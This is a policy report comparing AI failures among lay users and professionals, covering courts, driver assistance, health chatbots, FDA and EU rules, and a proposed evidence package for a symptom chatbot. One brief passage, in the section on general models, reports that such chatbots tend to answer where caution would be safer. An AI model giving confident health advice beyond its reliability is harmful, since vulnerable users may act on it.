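Estimates of AI use are uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, most of which came from self-represented people. The method may therefore detect AI-assisted writing by self-represented people better than by lawyers, which would exaggerate the difference in AI use between the two groups.

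Shah and Levy found AI-generated text in 18% of the federal court complaints they sampled from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite did not test their detector on legal text, and that such tools disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers. The objection has some merit, but the detector wrongly flagged only one complaint in 800 checks on filings from before modern chatbots. It is more likely to have missed AI-assisted complaints than to have wrongly flagged many.

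The database also can't show whether people without lawyers are worse off with AI. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that complaints with signs of AI use were more likely to be dismissed and no more likely to win. These complaints also came disproportionately from first-time filers, some of whom might otherwise have filed nothing. Dan Ho, who co-wrote the Stanford study, told Focal News that AI could improve complaints by people who have little other access to legal knowledge. A dismissed claim takes time from the filer and the court, and the filer also pays a filing fee, but people also lose out when they have a good claim and don't file it.

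### Test drivers and car owners

Driver assistance systems steer and brake while a person watches the road and takes over when necessary. Both paid test drivers and ordinary owners have used these systems. Both have to stay alert for mistakes by a system that is nearly always right, which is the same problem doctors have when they check AI advice.

Test drivers sometimes fail to watch the road. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the operator had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber for reducing the crew from two operators to one and rarely reviewing recordings of how operators behaved. A company can correct both failings with its own staff, but it can't put a second operator in every customer's car.

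The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, studied ordinary owners in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024. It started with 956 reported crashes and analysed 467 after excluding those with too little data or other causes. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or other obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Thirteen of these were fatal. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to judge, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds.

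NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with an Autopilot that drivers could use very freely, and that this led to foreseeable misuse. Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and checks through a software update. The agency then opened a review of that remedy, partly because owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse that part.

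In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, in about 2.9 million cars. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including cars running red lights and entering opposing lanes. It was examining, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. Better driver monitoring would not help much if the car ran a red light before an attentive driver could react.

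These cases do not show how much safer trained drivers are. Since 2021, companies have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA and state whether the driver was a consumer or a commercial or test operator, but they do not have to report how many miles each group drove. The crash counts are incomplete too, because Tesla mostly learned about crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes reported to police. Test drivers also use unfinished software on selected routes, so even complete figures would not isolate the effect of training.

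### Crises, poisoning and complaints

OpenAI is one of the few chatbot companies to have published how often worrying conversations occur. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to around 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, though some people may be in both groups.

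These figures estimate how many people in crisis use the product, not how many it harmed. Some would have been in the same state without it, and some may have found help through it. OpenAI has the conversations and could count them, but it generally can't see what people did afterwards. The figures also depend on how the company defines and detects a crisis, and because the signs are so rare, a small change in method can change the figures a lot.

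A single medical case can give more detail about the consequences of using AI but much less about the conversation with it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide bought online and ate it for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks. His initial bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

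The doctors never saw the man's conversation with the chatbot. When they asked an old version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and lacked a specific health warning. That would be reasonable advice for some kinds of cleaning, and the man may not have mentioned food. A chemist might have asked the same question safely. Without the original messages, nobody can tell whether the man left out his purpose or the chatbot's answer failed to account for it.

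Users also describe problems publicly. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven groups of chatbots. The most common complaints were about whether the system worked correctly and consistently. Secondary complaints varied by chatbot, with privacy prominent for Gemini and security for Claude. A language model classified the complaints and agreed with human coders on 87% of a sample of 200.

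Such complaints are a poor guide to errors that lay people cannot recognise. A programmer whose code fails knows that something is wrong and may post about it, while someone who believes a chatbot's false reassurance about a lump does not yet know there is anything to report. Of the 51 Reddit forums in the study, 31 were devoted to AI, so the people posting probably knew more about chatbots than most users do. The study did not separate experts from lay people.

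### How many people ask?

Surveys partly show how many people use AI for health advice, which is needed to estimate how often that advice fails. Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. About 13% of all adults therefore used a chatbot when false reassurance could have kept them from seeing a provider.

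Hua and colleagues cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five involved a user's own symptoms or a discussion of a condition. Questions about symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night, when professional help is hardest to reach.

Many people are inclined to believe AI's answers. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults. Between 63% and 70% trusted AI-generated information at least somewhat on each of five topics, including health and legal matters. Respondents still trusted experts more. Trust makes lay users less likely to check a wrong answer, though it is not necessarily a mistake, since many of the answers are right.

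The survey used an online panel, and 93% of its participants had used a chatbot. A 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC found that 58% of UK adults had used one. An estimate of harm per user could therefore change by more than half depending on which survey is used to count users. Surveys also count people rather than conversations, so someone who asks one question about a rash counts the same as someone who asks about their heart every night.

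### What should a failure record contain?

A failure record needs seven fields to allow a fair comparison of expert and public use. The table shows how fully four existing sources provide them.

| Field | FDA device reports | Charlotin's database | NHTSA crash reports | Bromide case report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User type | Yes, if the reporter fills it in | Yes | Yes | Yes, a lay user |
| Task | Sometimes, in the written account | Yes, a court filing | Partly, such as the type of road | Yes, changing his diet |
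| Input given | Sometimes, in the written account | Rarely | Partly, such as light and weather | No |
| Output | Partly, through device problem codes | Yes, the invented material | Partly | No, only a later test |
| Action taken | Sometimes, in the written account | Yes, the party filed it | Sometimes, in the written account | Yes |
| Outcome | Yes | Yes, for the case or the penalty | Yes | Yes |
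| Number of uses | No | No | No | No |

A failure record needs separate fields for the user's input and the model's output because they point to different remedies. If the man in the bromide case wrote that he wanted to eat the substitute, the model made a dangerous error. If he asked only about chemistry, the developer should consider having the model ask what the information is for. The record should also include what the user did, because the user may have ignored a correct answer.

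General collections of AI failures do not fill the gaps. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, relies largely on news reports, and journalists are more likely to report a poisoning than a delayed visit to a doctor. The database identifies the companies involved and the people harmed, but does not record how often the systems were used.

Legal reporting duties cover only some failures. FDA's reporting rules apply to a chatbot only if it is a medical device, and NHTSA's order covers only vehicles. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, but developers can report only the incidents they learn about. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers "critical safety incidents" such as deaths caused by loss of control over a model, which would not include bad medical advice given to one person.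 None of these duties produces records with all seven fields for ordinary chatbot use.

The AI developer has the input, the output and the number of conversations, while a hospital may know what the patient did and what happened to them. Combining their records would require the patient's consent or a strong legal basis, because a health conversation can be as private as a medical record.

A developer could draw a random sample of health conversations and ask those users, two weeks later, whether they have professional training, what they did and what happened. Unlike a collection of failures, this would show how often things go well and how often they go wrong, though the answers would be incomplete. The Fitbit study got usable diagnoses from few of its participants, and people who are in hospital or have died will not reply. The developer would have to look for those cases separately, through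 hospitals and relatives.

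## What do current rules ask of public and professional AI?

Current law seldom requires a developer to find out how lay users fare with its product. But US law distinguishes between medical software that advises professionals and software that advises patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the example of a program that identifies the class of over-the-counter allergy drug likely to suit a patient best and lists the medicines in that class. The program can fall outside device regulation if its maker intends it for health professionals, but it is a medical device if it advises patients, even though they can buy the medicines without seeing a doctor.

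### The exemption for professional software

Congress created this exemption in 2016. Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
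4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion excludes much of the data wearables produce. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a continuous monitor's readings form a pattern, so software that analyses them remains a device.

The third criterion excludes lay users. FDA counts only people with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care as professionals, and states that software offering recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One of its examples is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from planned meals, exercise and blood sugar. The program fails the third criterion because its user is a patient, and the fourth because the decision is urgent.

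A product that is a device can still be sold. FDA says it supports wider access to such software for patients, and under other policies it chooses not to enforce the device requirements for some low-risk functions. A product covered by this *enforcement discretion* is still a device, and FDA could decide to enforce the requirements later.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the information the software needs, and explaining in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also flag missing information for the professional. In one of FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its maker says only that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The software fails the criterion because the doctor can't tell which facts from the patient's record it used or which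 of them influenced the advice.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion even if its maker documents it well, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. FDA also says that automation bias increases under time pressure. The clinician version of the headache chatbot described earlier would therefore probably lose the exemption if its developer intended it for patients with possible brain bleeds.

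FDA relaxed its approach to the third criterion in January 2026. Software that gives one answer instead of a list of options still fails the criterion, but FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This allows a program to recommend, for example, a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider. FDA still oversees programs that make urgent predictions, such as the risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours.

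The exemption depends on whether professionals can review the advice, but FDA does not generally ask for evidence that they do. It says only that some developers may need usability tests to show that their products meet the fourth criterion. A product can therefore qualify without anyone having measured how often professionals catch its mistakes. In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians stopped at most 42% of the harmful advice they received, although they knew their patients and had the notes.

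### How general chatbots stay outside

Some health software for the public is exempt too. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that software solely for encouraging a healthy lifestyle is not a medical device if it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. If the software links healthy habits to a lower risk of certain chronic diseases, the FDA uses enforcement discretion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*.

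FDA also revised its wellness policy in January 2026. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) reports that the policy now covers non-invasive wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose, if the readings are used only for wellness, pose no safety risk and do not replace an authorised medical device.

A chatbot that discusses a user's chest pain does not fit the wellness category. Its developer relies instead on intended use, presenting the product as a source of information and stating that it does not diagnose or treat disease. OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT Health, telling users that it could use health records they upload to explain test results and help them prepare for appointments, but that it was not a diagnostic product. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that such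 products are medical devices despite these statements and that FDA should regulate them as such.

Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, disagreed. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* quotes him as saying of products that simply provide information, like ChatGPT or Google, that "we're not going to outrun that lion". He wanted to guard against major safety concerns, but not to shut down a product over one inaccurate answer. According to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, he preferred to let the market decide about products that make no medical-grade claims. He also argued that a one-time approval suits software poorly because software keeps improving.

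There are good reasons for this restraint. The FDA can't review a chatbot's answers to every possible question, and people have long looked up symptoms in books and on websites without the agency's involvement. If device rules applied to every health conversation, some developers would probably make their chatbots refuse medical questions, which would most hurt people with no doctor to ask.

But a chatbot, unlike a book, can tell a user what his own blood results mean for him. The present approach also rewards companies for claiming less. The maker of a watch app that checks for an irregular heart rhythm must test it on lay users, while the developer of a chatbot that discusses the same symptom, along with thousands of others, can avoid such tests by disclaiming any medical purpose. The research on disclaimers suggests that this statement may do little to change how people use the product.

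The case for regulation is strongest for services that connect to medical records, because their developers have clearly prepared them for questions about the user's own health. FDA has a policy for products that combine device functions with other functions, so it could in principle assess how a chatbot interprets test results without regulating the recipes it gives. Separating them would be difficult because the same model and chat window handle both, and one conversation can move from a recipe to a drug interaction. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026) reports that Makary announced work on a new regulatory framework for AI, which might address this.

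### What FDA's advisers said about therapy chatbots

FDA has asked outside experts how the requirements should change when a medical chatbot no longer needs a prescription. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed *generative AI* (systems that produce text or other content) for mental health on 6 November 2025. General chatbots were not the main subject. The chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* reports that FDA had by then authorised more than 1,200 AI devices in other areas but none for mental health.

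The committee considered an imaginary product that became less dependent on professionals at each step. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes four versions:

- a chatbot that a doctor prescribes to adults with major depression who are not in therapy, for use alone at home
- the same chatbot sold over the counter to people who already have the diagnosis
- an over-the-counter version that diagnoses depression itself and treats it without a professional
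- a version that does the same for several conditions related to sadness

For the prescription version, the committee wanted a professional to examine the patient first, partly to rule out physical causes and substance use. It also wanted the patient and the professional to agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse. After release, the prescriber should be able to see how the patient was using the chatbot. The members also discussed a one-tap button for emergency help and reminders of what the product is for. They agreed that the chatbot should make clear that it is not a human therapist.

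Once the product is available without a prescription, no one is guaranteed to examine the user, agree on the plan or look at the data. The committee suggested adding a way to confirm that the user has a diagnosed depressive disorder, but this would replace only part of the examination. It was more comfortable with treating mild symptoms this way than moderate or severe depression. Members said trials may need to show that the autonomous version performs as well as one with human involvement, and they wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period.

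A trial comparing the product with a version that has human involvement would directly measure what users lose when no professional is involved. It would not show whether the product helps people who would otherwise get no care, though the committee named earlier and broader access as a main benefit. A developer would need a second comparison to test that, and the members had doubts about the usual one, in which some participants wait for treatment.

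The committee was also cautious about children and adolescents. It said developers should design the product specifically for each age group, and it discussed limits on screen time and special training for prescribers. An over-the-counter product has no prescriber to train, and keeping adolescents away from an adult version would require a reliable age check. The committee only advises FDA, so its recommendations don't bind developers.

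### The EU's professional deployer

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between two main parties. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. The definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI "in the course of a personal non-professional activity", according to the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. So a hospital that uses a diagnostic system is a deployer, but a patient who uses one at home is not.

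Deployers have the most duties when a system is *high-risk*, a category that includes AI for hiring, education and many medical devices. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* explains that a medical device with AI is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital using such a system would have to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use and alert the provider if the system appears dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months.

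These duties cover several jobs that experts do around a tool, including supplying suitable input, checking the output and responding when something goes wrong. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to make these duties possible by enabling the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions to be comprehensible "to deployers" and does not mention lay users.

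When there is no deployer, someone else has to take over the deployer's duties, such as keeping logs. It would make little sense to fine a patient for failing to do this, and the provider is the obvious candidate. Article 14 allows providers to build oversight measures into the product, leave them to the deployer, or combine the two. In a product for home use, only the built-in measures can be relied on.

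For medical devices, the EU's older rules fill much of the gap. Hogan Lovells reports that, under official guidance from 2025, a "deployer" in the AI Act is not the same as a "user" in the device regulations, a term that includes lay people. The maker of a home medical device with AI therefore still has the extra duties towards lay users described earlier. Neither these duties nor the high-risk duties for medical devices apply to a general chatbot with no stated medical purpose.

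Even professional deployers don't have to meet the high-risk duties yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and education | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
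| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The 2026 regulation also weakened the duty on *AI literacy*, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. Now they must take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The duty covers staff and others who operate AI on the company's behalf, so neither version required a chatbot company to train its customers. The change matters more for professional releases, because a developer can't assume that a hospital's staff have reached a set standard just because the hospital complies with the law.

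The same regulation contains a stricter rule that does apply to products for the public. From 2 December 2026, it bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system for this purpose, or if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A disclaimer alone would not be enough. EU lawmakers could write a similar rule for chatbots that foreseeably give dangerous medical advice, but such advice is much harder to define than a forbidden image because the same answer can be dangerous for one patient and harmless for another.

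### Utah and California

Utah is testing a gradual transfer of work from doctors to software. The state can relax some of its own rules for a company that is testing a product. In January 2026, it announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. When a patient requests a renewal, the system asks questions and then either renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers with a potential for abuse and drugs for attention deficit disorder.

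Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicines before the system renews that class on its own. The design also limits the risk because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the list excludes some of the most dangerous ones, two limits that a general chatbot lacks.

Even so, 250 cases can't rule out rare errors. If the physicians found no serious mistakes in a class, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The physicians may also miss mistakes that begin with the patient. If a woman doesn't mention that she has started another medicine, and her record doesn't show it, the reviewing doctor has the same incomplete information as the software. Calling a random sample of patients would catch such omissions better than rereading their answers.

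California has instead regulated a type of product already available to the public. Its Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers *companion chatbots*, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not one. The operator must also publish and follow a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm that includes referring users to a crisis service. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break.

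The California definition depends largely on what the chatbot can do, so a company can't avoid the law merely by saying its product isn't for lonely people. But the law excludes some products by purpose, such as bots used only for customer service. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Like the failure records discussed earlier, these reports will be hard to interpret without the number of users or conversations. An increase could also mean only that the software has become better at recognising people in crisis.

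A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the federal government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before their release. But that month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

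### One company's two health products

Because general chatbots face so few requirements, developers largely decide what evidence to publish. OpenAI's launch announcements for two health products allow a direct comparison. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for the public on 7 January 2026. A day later, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for hospitals and other care organisations.

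| | ChatGPT Health | ChatGPT for Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Members of the public | Staff of organisations that buy it |
| Stated purpose | Understanding health information and preparing for appointments, but not diagnosis or treatment | Clinical, research and administrative work |
| Help with checking answers | Answers can draw on the user's own records | Citations with titles, journals and dates, and links to the organisation's own policies |
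| Control by others | Mostly left to the user | The organisation manages access and can keep audit logs |
| Evidence about the model | Doctors' assessments of its answers | Doctors' assessments of its answers |
| Evidence about people using AI | No trial with lay users | The study of clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya |

The hospital version fits the professional roles that US and EU law assume well. Citations help a doctor review the basis for a recommendation, and an organisation that controls access and logs can do much of what the AI Act will require of a deployer. A patient could also read the citations, but often couldn't judge whether a study applied to her.

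For the public version, OpenAI emphasised its work with more than 260 doctors, who had commented on the models' answers over 600,000 times. It also used its own benchmark, HealthBench, which scores a model's replies to realistic health conversations against criteria written by doctors. This is useful evidence about the quality of the answers, but it can't show whether a worried person would mention the decisive symptom or go to hospital when advised to.

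The evidence for the hospital version is stronger because it includes clinicians treating real patients, but it isn't a test of that product either. Penda's tool checked clinicians' notes automatically, whereas a doctor using ChatGPT for Healthcare usually has to decide to ask a question. A hospital that expects the same reduction in errors has to assume that its doctors will ask about the cases they are getting wrong.

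## What evidence should a public release need beyond a professional one?

A hospital that buys a chatbot can check whether its doctors ask it about the right cases, because the hospital has the doctors' names, the chat logs and the patients' later records. Nobody has all of this information for public users, so the developer has to collect much of the evidence itself, before release and in the first months afterwards.

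*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends testing a system's answers and also how it takes a history, handles missing or conflicting information, and hands patients over to a clinician. The rules for devices and medicines already require similar evidence about other products.

### Eight requirements carried over

In the table's last column, "inference" marks a requirement that follows from the methods and trials described earlier but that no law or published proposal applies to chatbots.

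| Requirement | Professional-only release | General-public release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated users and uses | Name the occupations, tasks and settings, and verify users | Cover every common use, including those the developer did not intend | Law for medical devices; inference for general chatbots |
| Critical tasks | List them for each profession and setting; training can be one of the controls | Make a new list, and control serious errors through design | EU law for medical devices; inference for general chatbots |
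| Comprehension of limits | Check that users know when the tool is unreliable | Show people real answers and ask what they would do next, and how soon | US law for heart-rhythm apps sold to the public; otherwise inference |
| Self-selection | Leave the choice of cases to the professional or employer | Test whether people recognise when not to use it, or have software screen them | US law for medicines sold with a screening condition; inference for chatbots |
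| Summative test | Test at least 15 people from each profession | Test at least 15 from each group of lay users, then compare with what people do now | FDA's recommendation for devices; the comparison is inference |
| Monitored early release | Start in a few hospitals that can supervise use | Start with a limited number of users, while clinicians review conversations | Proposal by the UK's National Commission for AI medical devices; inference for general chatbots |
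| Failure reporting | Hospital and developer both report | Developer also looks for failures by following up users | Law for devices and, in the EU, for serious incidents with the most powerful models; follow-up is inference |
| Triggers for retesting | A new profession, setting, task or interface | The same, plus any update that noticeably changes the answers | FDA's recommendation for devices; inference for chatbots |

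Even a professional release requires a lot of work. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, a review from January 2026, recommends that radiology departments name an accountable clinician, track versions, check samples of the output and set up a process for handling errors. It describes clinician supervision as the only defensible arrangement for now. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* adds limits on content, set points at which a human takes over, and tests in patients' languages. After a public release, only the developer can do these things.

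Digital Health's *Move over Dr Google* doubts that the public understands the limits of such tools well enough to know where a query ends and a diagnosis begins, and so argues that a disclaimer above the text box is not enough.

The row on early release comes from an independent commission set up by the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the idea to the "L-plates" that British learner drivers display. A new AI model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and get fuller authorisation once it had performed safely in practice. In October the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, but it promised only to explore the options for this one, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*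 (2026).

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* explains that early deployment could go through healthcare providers that have shown they are ready for AI. A person at home has no such provider, so the developer of a public chatbot would have to pay clinicians to supervise. The proposals also cover only medical devices. The MHRA plans to consult next year on which AI products count as devices, and the outcome will determine whether any of the proposals apply to chatbots.

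### The same answer for different users

An average can hide a group for whom a product is unsafe. For example, advice to drink plenty of water suits most people with a fever, but it could harm a man with heart failure whose doctor has told him to limit fluids. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) studied how much such circumstances matter when people ask AI about health and money.

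The researchers collected about 2,700 Reddit posts, had language models turn them into general questions, and chose 48 that anyone might ask. People who reported professional experience in health care or financial advice then wrote profiles of invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation, chronic illness or little skill with technology.

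GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without knowing anything about the user. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with a particular profile. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. For users with medium vulnerability, scores were about a point lower than for a generic user on health questions and almost the same on financial ones. For users with low vulnerability, the answers scored the same as for a generic user or higher.

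If one user in ten is highly vulnerable and gets answers rated 3, while the rest get answers rated 5, the average is 4.8, which still looks safe. A developer that reports only the average would miss the lower rating for vulnerable users.

In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. This raised the score for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. The results were similar whether the researchers added the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they would mention. On health questions, the two lists of five shared 4.5 facts on average.

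This seems to conflict with the trials in which people left out decisive information, possibly because the facts here were personal circumstances such as income, whereas patients in the trials omitted symptoms and medicines. Participants also only ranked what they would disclose, which may differ from what they would type when worried.

The two-point drop doesn't measure harm, because nobody followed the advice. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against human experts' ratings, and a model may rate an answer lower just because the profile describes someone poor, ill and alone. AI judges can also disagree a lot on hard cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues deliberately picked 24 triage answers that were difficult to classify, and their two AI judges agreed on only 13.

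The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. Answers from all three models scored lower for highly vulnerable users on both subjects, and general advice is unlikely to suit people with several serious problems as well as it suits everyone else. That is reason enough to test vulnerable groups separately, which can show how much worse the answers are for them, if at all.

### An evidence package for the symptom chatbot

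Suppose the company with the headache chatbot is testing both versions. It tries the professional one with 15 doctors who see patients in person and 15 nurses who give advice by telephone, since the nurses can't examine anyone. If the company relies on these users to catch wrong answers, it also has to plant a few wrong answers among many good ones and count how many the users catch. The hospitals can then monitor everyday use.

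The public version needs at least five groups:

- adults without a long-term illness
- adults who take several medicines for a long-term illness
- adults with limited literacy
- adults who write in a second language
- parents and carers who ask about somebody else

Teenagers are a sixth group if the service admits them. Each group should include some people who live alone, have little money or have no regular doctor. Kempermann and colleagues' results suggest that people with several of these problems are the most likely to get unsuitable advice.

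The package has three stages, and each has a result that would stop the release. The limits are judgements, and a regulator could reasonably set stricter ones.

| Stage | People | Question | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability test | 75, with 15 from each group | Does the design lead people into serious errors? | A serious error that a practical design change could prevent |
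| Comparison trial | 2,000, with 400 from each group | Do people make better decisions with the chatbot than without it? | No clear improvement overall, or worse decisions in any group |
| Limited release | 1,500 users with known outcomes | How often does a consultation end in a seriously unsafe decision? | More than 8 such decisions |

In the usability test, the company could show participants a short film instead of giving them a list of symptoms. In the film, a man holds his head, turns his whole body to look sideways because his neck is stiff, and takes a tablet from a box with the name of his blood thinner on it. The participant then asks the chatbot for help on the man's behalf. If several participants don't mention the tablets and the chatbot doesn't ask about them, the company has to change the design and test it again.

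Testing fifteen people per group will reveal most of the common faults, but it can't show whether the chatbot helps. To find that out, the company gives 2,000 people one emergency and two minor cases each, in random order so that they can't guess which is the emergency. Half use the chatbot, and the other half do what they normally would, such as searching the web or ringing a relative. Doctors decide beforehand how soon each case needs care.

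In the German trial, about a third of participants misjudged emergencies before reading any advice. If the chatbot really reduced that to a fifth, a group with 200 people on each side would appear to do worse with it only about once in a thousand trials. If it raised the share of wrong decisions by ten percentage points, the group would appear to do worse about 98% of the time. The rule that no group may do worse would rarely block a chatbot that helps this much and would usually block one that does this much harm. If the chatbot makes no difference to a group, that group would appear to do worse about half the time, and the company would need more participants to tell whether the chatbot was harming them.

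The third stage estimates the rate of serious errors in real use. A serious error is a decision that puts the user in serious danger and that the chatbot caused or failed to prevent, such as staying at home with a brain bleed. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 1,500 people will include about 15 such decisions, and the estimate will range from roughly 0.6% to 1.6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the company can find at most 8 in a sample of that size.

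A smaller sample could in theory be enough, because finding no serious errors among 299 people would also show that the rate is below 1%. But a chatbot with a true rate of 0.5% would fail that test more than three times in four, because at least one error is likely among that many people. With 1,500 people, the same chatbot would pass about two times in three, and one with a true rate of 0.3% would pass 96% of the time.

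Outcomes are the hardest part to obtain. In the Fitbit study, only 9% of the people who finished a conversation reported a usable diagnosis. At that rate, the company would need about 17,000 users to get 1,500 outcomes, so it should budget for telephone calls and, with users' consent, access to hospital records. A random sample will contain few people from the smaller groups, so the company should follow up with extra users from those groups and report their results separately.

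In the first months, clinicians would read a random sample of conversations, and the company would track:

- how often the emergency message failed to appear when a clinician saw a danger sign
- how many people left before answering the chatbot's questions, and at which question
- what users in each group did next and what happened to them
- how many people went to an emergency department without needing to
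- reports of harm from users, relatives and hospitals

If a death or serious injury may be linked to the chatbot's advice, the company should stop admitting new users until it understands what happened. A gradual rise in the number of people who leave early is less alarming, but it could mean the questions have become too long, and those who leave may be the most ill.

### No single use, and constant updates

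A general model has no single use to test. BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor dietitian or therapist* (2025) describes ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as "everything chatbots", which tend to answer even when caution or refusal would be safer. The article contrasts them with purpose-built medical models, whose behavior developers can limit.

A developer can't test every use of a general model, but most uses don't need testing because a bad recipe or a dull poem does little harm. Suppose the developer picks ten common uses where a mistake could be serious, such as medicines, debt, eviction and electrical repairs. Testing 15 people from each of five groups on each use would take 750 people. Estimating error rates for all ten uses would take 15,000 outcomes, which is a lot of work but manageable for a company with hundreds of millions of users. These tests would still miss rare and unforeseen uses.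 Kempermann and colleagues concede that testing every combination of user and situation may be impractical, and recommend starting with vulnerable people in high-stakes situations.

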